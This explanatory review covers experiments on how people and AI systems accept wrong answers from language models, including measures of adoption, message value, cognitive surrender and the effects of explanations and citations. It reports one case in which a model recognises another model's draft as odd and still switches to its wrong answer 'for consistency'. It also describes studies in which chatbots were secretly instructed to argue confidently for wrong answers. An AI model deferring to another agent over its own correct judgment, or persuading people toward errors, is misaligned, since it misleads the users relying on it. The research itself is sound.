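# How people and AI systems come to accept wrong answers from language models, and what checking and source labels do about it

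## What adopting a wrong answer means and how experiments measure it

Language models are programs that produce text in reply to questions or instructions; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. They answer fluently whether or not the answer is right. A person who asks one for a fact, a diagnosis or a line of code has to decide whether to use the answer, and so does a second AI system when software passes one model's output to another. Psychologists have studied how people make such decisions since long before chatbots existed. In "judge-advisor" experiments, which go back to the 1980s, one person makes a judgment, receives someone else's, and decides how far to revise their own. Much of the research on language models keeps this set-up with a model as the adviser, and some studies also use a model as the judge.

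In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On some problems, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident rationale. Participants then had to type an answer.

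The AI case comes from Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. They also gave it passages that described Wang as a Hong Kong-born American director and Richter as born in Connecticut. Working alone, the model answered Richter, which the benchmark counts as correct. When the prompt also contained another model's draft that answered Wang, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then gave Wang as its own answer "for consistency".

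### The basic terms

The *receiver* is the person or AI system that gets a language model's answer, the *upstream answer*, before committing to an answer or decision of its own. The receiver's *solo answer* is the one it gives, or would give, without seeing the upstream answer. *Adoption* means that the receiver's final answer matches the upstream answer, and the adoption rate for wrong answers is the share of wrong upstream answers that receivers match.

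DeepSeek's switch from Richter to Wang is an adoption. It is also a *correct-to-wrong change*, because the solo answer was right and the answer after the message was wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong upstream answers, and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones.

All of these terms describe the answers receivers give, whatever they think of the source. A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting those answers, because people's opinions of advice can differ from how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

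### Why agreement does not show influence

In the director case, the solo answer is on record, so the message's influence is clear. The influence is less clear in the puzzle case, because someone who types "10 cents" after reading the chatbot's argument for it has adopted a wrong answer but might have given that answer anyway.

In Shaw and Nave's data, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on 52.8% of the trials with faulty advice, so they adopted the wrong answer in roughly 42 of every 100 such trials. Accuracy across all trials with faulty advice was 31.5%, compared with 45.8% in a group that had no chatbot, or about 14 fewer correct answers per 100 trials. Most of the 42 adoptions therefore probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway, which is unsurprising because the experimenters chose errors people make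 by intuition as the faulty advice.

The same thing happens with models. On a benchmark of database queries, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched 93% of the wrong upstream answers it received. That figure includes 84% on items it could not solve alone either, and only 9% on items it could.

Researchers who record a person's first answer can distinguish agreeing with the AI from switching to its answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, reports both. The *agreement fraction* is the proportion of final answers that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, the AI agrees with 70 of the first answers, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 6 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is 76%, and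 the switch fraction is 20%. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also measures switching as a share of initial disagreements, and points out that this requires no correct answer. The measure therefore works for budget decisions or matters of opinion, but a high switch fraction may be good or bad. To tell overreliance from underreliance, an experimenter has to split the disagreements by who was right.

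### Three ways to recover the solo answer

The oldest way to measure whether advice changes someone's answer is to ask the question both before and after giving the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular option, and answered those five again. In one of the published conversations, the model argued for the right answer in four exchanges and then talked a participant out of a correct answer. The participant's first answer shows what they would have said without the model's advice.

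A weakness of this design is that people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, including skin-lesion diagnosis, fake-video detection and review classification, with advice from various kinds of AI systems. When the advice contradicted a person's first answer, people accepted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. In ordinary use, many people read the chatbot's answer before forming their own, so these figures may understate how often they adopt its answers. Asking people to answer first may also be a safeguard, since a study of physicians cited by Fu and Hanaki (2024) in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* found that diagnoses were best when AI advice came after an initial diagnosis. Some people change their minds whenever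 they are asked twice, so a careful experiment also needs a group that answers twice without advice.

Experiments that use random assignment do not need to collect an answer from each person before giving advice. One group gets advice, a comparable group gets none, and the difference in accuracy is the effect of the advice. Shaw and Nave did this with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. For the chatbot group, they also randomised whether the chatbot's answer to each problem was right. Because each person appears in only one group, the 14-point fall in accuracy is a net figure and cannot show which people the chatbot led from a right answer to a wrong one.

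Experiments have to assign advice at random because people who choose to consult a chatbot differ from those who do not. Shaw and Nave found that participants with more trust in AI opened the chat more often, so the 79.8% comes from cases that lean somewhat toward trusting participants. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) shows that random assignment can reverse a result. When participants could decline the advice, confidence in themselves rose more among those who declined, but when the experimenters assigned advice at random, it rose more among those who received it.

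Experiments can make a better comparison when the receiver is a language model. A fresh run carries no memory of the last one, so the experimenter can run the same item twice, once with the upstream message shown and once with it hidden, and each item serves as its own control. Gong and colleagues did this with the question and the evidence held constant, filling the message field with "N/A" in the hidden version. In further runs, they reversed the message's conclusion. Because a model's output can vary between runs even at settings meant to prevent that, they counted an item as one the receiver could solve alone only if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the message.

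### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a receiver can move part of the way. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which Fu and Hanaki use in an Osaka experiment on spotting AI-written news:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 80 and the final estimate is 70, the weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, meaning the receiver moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement, 0.5 means the advice and the first estimate count equally, and 1 means full adoption. The weight is negative if the receiver moves away from the advice and above 1 if the receiver overshoots it.

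The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Influence could not be detected in that case anyway. The formula also leaves out the true answer, so a weight of 0.75 reflects an improvement if the true figure is 80 and a mistake if it is 40.

The average of this measure depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the advice is 40 points away in one trial and the receiver moves 30, while in another it is 4 points away and the receiver does not move. The plain average of the two weights is 0.375. A least-squares fit of movement on distance gives about 0.74, because the trial with the wider gap has much more influence on the fit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this difference between averaging within participants and pooling all rounds in a regression. The difference is one reason not to compare weights across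 papers too closely.

### What a message is worth

Wrong answers do harm and right answers do good, often in the same experiment. *Message value* is the balance: accuracy with the upstream answer shown minus accuracy with it hidden. Four quantities determine it in a simple model. Let

- s be the receiver's solo accuracy,
- p the accuracy of the upstream answers,
- g the share of solo errors that a right upstream answer repairs,
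- h the share of solo successes that a wrong upstream answer destroys.

A message can help only where the receiver would fail and the upstream answer is right. If the two err independently, this happens on a share p(1 − s) of the questions, and the receiver gains g of them. A message can do harm only where the receiver would succeed and the upstream answer is wrong, a share (1 − p)s, and the receiver loses h of them. So

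message value = p(1 − s)g − (1 − p)sh

Take a receiver that is right 60% of the time alone, an upstream model that is right 80% of the time, g = 0.7 and h = 0.3. Out of 100 questions:

| | Upstream answer right | Upstream answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solo answer right | 48 questions, all stay right | 12 questions, 3.6 become wrong |
| Solo answer wrong | 32 questions, 22.4 become right | 8 questions, all stay wrong |

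The gain is 22.4 and the loss 3.6, so the message value is +18.8 percentage points and accuracy rises from 60% to 78.8%.

Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy, sh / [(1 − s)g + sh]. In the example this is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. An upstream model that is wrong more than half the time, and much worse than the receiver, can still help. This is possible only because the receiver adopts right answers more readily than wrong ones (g > h). If g and h are equal, the break-even accuracy is s, and the message helps only when its source is more accurate than the receiver. A receiver that copies everything has g = h = 1, and the value reduces to p − s.

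A receiver that is more accurate on its own has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to lose. If s rises to 0.9 and the other values stay the same, the break-even accuracy rises to about 0.79. At p = 0.8, the message value is then only +0.2 points, the difference between 5.6 repaired errors and 5.4 destroyed successes per 100 questions. Because a value near zero can hide many destroyed successes, it should be reported with the number of correct-to-wrong changes. In theory, extra information cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it, and Gong and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that the receiver fails to ignore wrong messages.

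Shaw and Nave's participants scored 45.8% alone, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which gives g ≈ 0.46 and h ≈ 0.31 in the formula. With a chatbot that is right half the time, the message value is about +5 points, and the break-even accuracy is about 0.36. These values describe the effect of having a chatbot available, since they include participants who never opened it.

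The simple model makes some assumptions, and the evidence casts doubt on each of them. The first is that p is independent of s, meaning that upstream errors are no more common on the questions the receiver finds hard. Berger and colleagues make a similar assumption in their own model, yet in their data people and AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. When a wrong AI answer contradicted one person, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled the disagreement, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time.

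To correct for overlapping errors, let c be the amount by which the share of questions that both get right exceeds ps. The room for repair and the room for damage both shrink by c, so the message value falls by c(g − h). Berger and colleagues' rounded figures imply a c of about 0.03, which would lower the message value in the example from +18.8 to +17.6 points. That is a small change, but overlap would matter more if the upstream model and the receiver were closely related models that fail on the same questions.

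The formula also ignores cases where correct advice hurts or wrong advice helps. Among the correct-to-wrong changes where Gong and colleagues could tell whether the upstream answer was correct, about a tenth occurred even though it was. Wrong messages sometimes helped a receiver solve an item it could not have solved alone, usually because the message's reasoning contained the correct answer despite its wrong conclusion. The break-even calculation also holds g and h fixed while p changes, but a receiver that keeps encountering errors may become warier, in which case g and h would change along with p.

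### Answers that are wrong on purpose

In many of these experiments, the researchers decide when the upstream answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a faulty answer on about half the trials. Jones and colleagues set their adviser's accuracy over the opening conversations at 100%, 50% or 0%. These percentages don't measure how often GPT-4o or any other model makes mistakes in actual use.

An adoption rate is the share of wrong answers that a receiver accepts out of those it is given. Multiplying it by the model's error rate gives the share of all questions on which the receiver ends up with a wrong answer from the model. With an adoption rate of 80%, a model that errs on half the questions produces 40 adopted errors per 100 questions, and one that errs on 2% produces 1.6. News reports that people "believe AI 80% of the time when it is wrong" leave out the error rate, which can vary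 enormously between models and kinds of question.

There are still good reasons to plant errors. Natural errors cluster on hard questions, where the receiver would struggle too, so comparing right and wrong natural answers mixes the effect of the answer with the difficulty of the question. Randomising correctness separates the two by giving some people a right answer and others a wrong one to the same puzzle. Planting errors also supplies enough wrong answers to count, which a highly accurate model would not.

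Planted errors may be cruder than a model's own mistakes, or fall on questions that no current model would get wrong. A defence that works against them may therefore fail against the errors models actually make. Gong and colleagues compared injected conflicts with naturally occurring errors on one benchmark and found that step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek's adoption of the injected ones from 45% to 9% but left its adoption of the natural ones roughly unchanged. The frequency of planted errors is also artificial. A person who sees a wrong answer every other time has far more reason to be suspicious than one who sees a wrong answer once a month.

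### Labels, citations and statements of accuracy

Experiments on one kind of information that accompanies an answer don't settle questions about other kinds. A *provenance label* identifies where an answer came from, such as "made with AI", "from a tool" or "from an expert", but not whether the answer is true. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, participants estimated the "authenticity" of news articles, meaning the share of the text that a human had written. Authenticity in this sense doesn't establish accuracy, because both humans and AI can write true or false articles.

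A citation names a document that is supposed to support the answer. It gives the receiver *verification access*, the ability to compare the answer with something else. A *check* is that comparison, made for example by opening the source or asking a second system. A receiver with access may never check, and the document may not support the answer. *Feedback* means telling the receiver, after it has answered, whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues revealed the correct option after each conversation in some of their experiments and withheld it in others.

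A statement of accuracy, such as "right on 80% of questions like this one", gives the receiver an estimate of p. Jones and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems with a higher stated accuracy. A provenance label gives no such number, though receivers may infer one, and actual wordings often mix source with reliability. For example, one label that Gong and colleagues tried, "An unverified tool produced the following draft", names a source and also suggests how reliable it is. They also tried a general warning that the message might contain errors, and a specific one naming the piece of evidence that the upstream answer contradicted. The specific warning gives the receiver the result of a check that someone else has already made.

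Whether a label protects people should be judged by *discernment*, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones, because a label can lower belief in both. If readers believe 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, discernment is 30 points. A label that lowers both figures by 10 points leaves discernment at 30. Readers accept fewer falsehoods but reject more truths, and they are no better at telling them apart.

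## How often people accept wrong answers from a language model

The puzzle experiment with 359 people was the first of three that Shaw and Nave ran with the same puzzles and optional chatbot. The three experiments and a small online replication include 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one problem. Each participant worked through seven problems.

In Study 1, right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 14. Having a chatbot also increased people's confidence, which averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 in the group without one. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

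### What 79.8% and 73.2% are percentages of

Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that participants followed the chatbot's advice on 73.2% of the trials where they had opened it and it was wrong. Participants rejected the advice and answered correctly on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on 7.1%. In Study 1 alone, they followed wrong advice on 79.8% of such trials. The overall rate is lower partly because it includes a group in Study 3 that earned money for right answers and followed wrong advice much less often.

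So neither figure is a share of people, and neither means that participants accepted everything they read. In Study 1, people who opened the chat followed right advice 92.7% of the time, 13 percentage points more often than they followed wrong advice. They were only slightly selective, even though they had the whole puzzle in front of them and could have worked it out.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

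In Study 2, 485 participants could use a chatbot on every problem except one, which was placed at random. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without a chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. On trials where they opened the chat, they followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

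The time limit seems instead to have hurt people who rejected the advice. In the pooled data, successful rejections under time pressure fell to 6.2% of trials, and unsuccessful ones rose to 13.8%. Some of the unsuccessful rejections may be timeouts, which the researchers scored as wrong answers. The pooled figures imply that people under time pressure followed wrong advice about 80% of the time, but Study 2's own figure is 72.3%. This makes the time-pressure result the least settled of the three studies' results.

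In Study 3, 450 people took part online. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right.

| Study 3 | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, chat opened | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed right advice, chat opened | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
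| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on the problem without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, without making them more likely to reject correct advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce uncritical acceptance but don't remove it.

However, the same treatment raised accuracy on the problem without a chatbot by 22 points, so people were thinking harder in general. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group, compared with how each group did alone. The drop was larger in the paid group, even though they rejected more wrong answers, because more of them would have been right on their own. Each person solved only one problem alone, so the difference between 12 and 19 is uncertain, but there is no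 sign that the treatment reduced the harm from wrong advice. The paid group also received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback.

Participants in Study 3 also rated their confidence after every problem. Their ratings averaged 82.2 with a chatbot available and 77.5 without, and were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

### Who followed the wrong advice

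Trust in AI predicted whether people followed wrong advice more strongly than any other trait Shaw and Nave measured. In the pooled data, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had more than four times the odds of following wrong advice rather than correctly rejecting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*, had about half the odds. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence had odds nearly two thirds lower.

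These are correlations, and participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so a good or bad experience with the chatbot may have affected their answers. In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but those who did were not reliably better at resisting a wrong answer.

### When people can say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether answers were right or wrong, but not whether people would have preferred to give none. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly measured whether people chose not to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5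 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants never learned the model's name. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From Study 1b on, the researchers used recordings of its wrong answers instead. Studies 2 to 4 added stakes for half the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

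| Study | Participants | Stakes | "I don't know": without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% / 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% / 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
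| 4 | | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In every comparison, "I don't know" responses almost disappeared when an AI answer was available. Only Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence. Without stakes, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people who had no AI and 75.9 among people who did. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The rating question may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why so few people in Study 2 said "I don't know" even without AI, and the researchers dropped it from the later studies. Across the groups without stakes in Studies 2 to 4, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, about a third as often as people without it (27.5%).

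People with AI must have given up some right answers that they knew or would have guessed. In Study 4 without stakes, about 38% of answers were wrong in the group without AI and about 92% in the group with it. Of that 54-point rise, 34 points came from fewer "I don't know" answers and 20 from fewer right answers.

The fall in accuracy depends somewhat on the scoring, though. The researchers accepted "a car" as the vehicle a character drives, and green, brown or blue as the color of the turtle. Someone guessing alone could easily score a point with a vague answer, while someone who copied the model's specific claim that the character drives a Fiat 500 could not. The scoring doesn't affect the "I don't know" results.

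### What the stakes changed

In three studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, having an AI answer available did not significantly weaken the effect of stakes on how often people said "I don't know". The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people say it more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. In Study 2, stakes made no significant difference with or without AI. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment rule at every question, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it.

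The stakes were small, but participants still chose poorly under the payment rule. In Study 3, the averages for people with both AI and stakes imply about 16% right answers and 76% wrong ones. That works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. Anyone who answered "I don't know" throughout would have lost nothing.

People relied less on the AI when money was at stake. In Study 3, the average number of times they asked for its advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. That gain could have come from seeing fewer wrong answers, but in Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question, and accuracy still doubled from 7% to 14%. The paid participants must therefore have rejected more of the answers they saw.

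In the earlier studies, people who clicked to ask the AI may already have decided to give an answer, so the AI may have had less influence on that decision than it seemed. Study 4 removed this doubt by showing the AI's answer automatically, and "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1%. People increasingly see AI answers without asking for them, in summaries above search results or suggestions in writing software, and choosing not to consult an AI does not protect them when its answer is already on the page.

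### When the errors are the model's own

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested people with analyses from eight models without controlling which analyses were wrong. Shaw and Nave had decided when the AI would be wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions it would fail. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. After choosing an answer, they read a model's analysis of the question and could then revise. Over 939 such cases, their average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

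With GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that was right on 86.7% of its questions, participants changed from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6% of cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 20.0% and zero. Even with a small Llama-based model that was right only half the time, participants changed to the right answer more often (15.1%) than to a wrong one (6.6%). The 939 cases were divided among eight models, so 2.4% is only a few answers, and the zero for Gemini is weak evidence that it does no harm.

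These participants often rejected the model's answer when it differed from their own. Across all eight models, when the model was right and the person's first answer was wrong, the person changed to the right answer only 36.4% of the time. That is close to the 34% that Berger and colleagues found in their pooled data, where people had also committed to an answer first. When the model was wrong and the person was right, the person changed to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. By these figures, people lost more by ignoring the model's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

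People sometimes changed their answer to one the model had not given. In 32 cases, they switched to the right answer after a model had given a wrong one, and in 19 they switched to a wrong answer after a model had given the right one. Those 19 may be more than half of the harmful changes, since harmful changes made up only around 3% of all cases. Cheng and colleagues attribute such switches to the wording of the analyses. Some may instead be ordinary changes of mind, which can't be ruled out because the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without advice.

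### How high adoption and a net benefit fit together

The harm rate of 2.4% is much lower than the adoption rate of 79.8% because it is a share of all cases, including the great majority in which GPT-5.1 was right and those in which the person was wrong to begin with. The adoption rate covers only cases in which the chatbot was wrong and the person was looking at its answer.

The two can be put on the same footing by supposing that Shaw and Nave's participants had an adviser as accurate as GPT-5.1 was on the medical questions. Weighting their Study 1 accuracy with right and with wrong advice accordingly gives

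0.867 × 71.0 + 0.133 × 31.5 ≈ 65.7%

compared with 45.8% for people working alone. The benefit is about 20 points, made up of nearly 22 gained from right advice and about 2 lost to wrong advice. These are much like the results for GPT-5.1, even though the people behind them followed four out of five wrong answers that they read. The closeness is partly luck, since the tasks and designs differ and the calculation treats planted errors as if they were natural ones. But the two experiments don't contradict each other. Most of the apparent conflict comes from how often the adviser errs. Marcoccia and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which the adviser is almost never right and any readiness to follow it does damage.

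High adoption of errors can even be part of a fairly good policy, if the only alternative is to be more suspicious of everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of its cases, gives a formula for this. If x is the share of right advice that people follow and y the share of wrong advice that they override, then

accuracy of person and AI together = 0.75x + 0.25y

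Suppose someone follows 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Then x is 0.9, y is 0.2 and accuracy is 72.5%. If this person becomes warier and follows both kinds of advice 10 percentage points less often, accuracy drops to 67.5%, even though the person accepts fewer wrong answers. With this AI, wariness improves accuracy only if the share of wrong advice followed falls more than three times as much as the share of right advice followed.

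When participants in that experiment overrode the AI, they introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. Presenting the advice differently changed how often they followed it but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Payment and feedback helped more with this in Shaw and Nave's Study 3, where the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice widened from about 8 points to about 35.

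### Surrender, a lower threshold or reasonable delegation

Shaw and Nave call what they found *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. In a 2026 article from Wharton Executive Education, part of the business school where both researchers work, Shaw describes AI as an expert in many fields that speaks confidently and rarely says a subject is outside its area. Chatbot users therefore get few of the warnings that a human expert's hesitation would give them.

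Surrender describes how a person thinks, but Shaw and Nave inferred it from people's answers. They counted a trial as surrender whenever someone followed wrong advice, and as offloading whenever someone rejected wrong advice and answered correctly. A person who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing therefore counted as surrendering, as did a person who had already thought of the same wrong answer, such as 10 cents for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

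One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study correctly answered a question about cervical cancer, then switched to a wrong option after reading in the model's analysis that the virus disrupts the normal regulation of the cell cycle. That phrase seemed to support the wrong option, so the participant was still reasoning about the question when they made the mistake.

Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their results fit equally well with the idea that the answer raises people's confidence and leaves the threshold unchanged. For example, if people answer whenever their confidence exceeds 50 out of 100, an AI answer that lifts it from 30 to 76 will stop them from saying "I don't know" without moving the threshold. To show that the threshold falls, an experimenter would have to find that people with AI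 answer at confidence levels at which people without it hold back. The averages from Study 2 can't show that. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, feel they have less to lose by committing to an answer, or miss the signal that would have made them pause.

A third, competing account is that people sensibly delegate to a tool that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design excludes sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. That rules out delegation that improves people's answers, but delegating could still have looked reasonable beforehand, because nobody told participants how accurate the model was. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions,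 all three failed on the vehicle question but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these had grounds to expect a right answer, and couldn't learn otherwise from six questions without feedback. In the experiments where Jones and colleagues revealed the right option after each conversation, participants could see whether the model had been right.

The effect of financial stakes is the best evidence against pure delegation. When errors cost money, participants in Studies 2 and 3 consulted the AI less, and those in Study 4 rejected more of its answers. If they had believed that the AI knew more than they did, they should have consulted it at least as often. Some of them evidently doubted the AI but acted on their doubts only when money was involved. They might instead have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without AI could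 have done that too, and stakes did not change their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4.

Shaw and Nave reason that if people defer to a chatbot because they think it is accurate, seeing its errors should weaken their deference. It did, but paid participants who got feedback still followed wrong advice 58% of the time. This test is less decisive than it looks, because each of them had access to a chatbot on only six problems. The chatbot was wrong on about half of these, and people typically opened it about half the time, so most would have seen it make one or two mistakes. That gives someone who had found chatbots reliable before little reason to stop trusting one.

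The results on trust also fit delegation. People who rated AI as more trustworthy followed it more, as we would expect if they were acting on their beliefs about its accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI system tended to follow its advice more, while those who attributed emotions to it followed its advice slightly less. The study was correlational, but it suggests that belief in the system's competence is a likelier cause of following its advice than a feeling of companionship.

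People can think about whether to delegate to an AI and still decide on the basis of bad information. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegate based on their beliefs and confidence as well as accuracy. They carry those beliefs from one task to another and only partly revise them when they see how the AI performs. Someone who has learned to trust a model on questions it handles well may then trust it on one it gets wrong, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. This explains most of the findings on wrong advice better than the idea that people generally stop thinking, but it doesn't explain why people kept their doubts to themselves until they were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. Telling participants in such a test the AI's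 error rate would make it much easier to distinguish misplaced trust from a failure to think.

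## Which features of an answer make people accept or doubt it

A chatbot's answer usually comes with other material, such as reasons, links to web pages or a phrase like "I'm not sure". In the puzzle experiments, every faulty answer carried a short, confident rationale, so Shaw and Nave's results can't show how much the rationale contributed. Other researchers have varied this material while keeping the answer the same.

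Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person had three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Of ChatGPT's 48 first responses, 34 were right and 13 were wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right responses and 9 of the wrong ones. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as with a right one (5.97). Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, but gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

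One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained an answer, the more they could rely on it. Another lost trust when it answered simple questions inconsistently. Participants also asked for sources. In 11 cases over both rounds, ChatGPT was wrong and the participant was right. The participant had checked a source in 7 of these. Sixteen people are too few to measure the effect of any of this, so the researchers used the comments to design a larger experiment.

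### An experiment with prepared answers

The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. They asked 308 American adults eight two-option questions each and showed them answers from "Theta", a fictional model. To make the questions hard, the researchers wrote 32 from children's fact books and kept only the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

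Each participant saw Theta give four right and four wrong answers. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both. Participants did not know that Theta was right only half the time, and they got no feedback.

The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

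| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers had nothing attached, people agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones, because the wrong option looks more plausible on the chosen questions. Many participants would have picked the wrong option without Theta, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

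### Explanations

An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, a difference that Kim and colleagues report was not significant. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it explained its wrong answer.

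A smaller experiment with an older ChatGPT model had already shown the danger of explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset written to fool readers. One group got no help, a second got ten passages from Wikipedia, a third got a ChatGPT explanation that stated a verdict on the claim, and a fourth got both the passages and the explanation. The fifth group got two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

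| Help given | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and with explanations they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanations were much less accurate than those who read passages, and did worse than people with no help.

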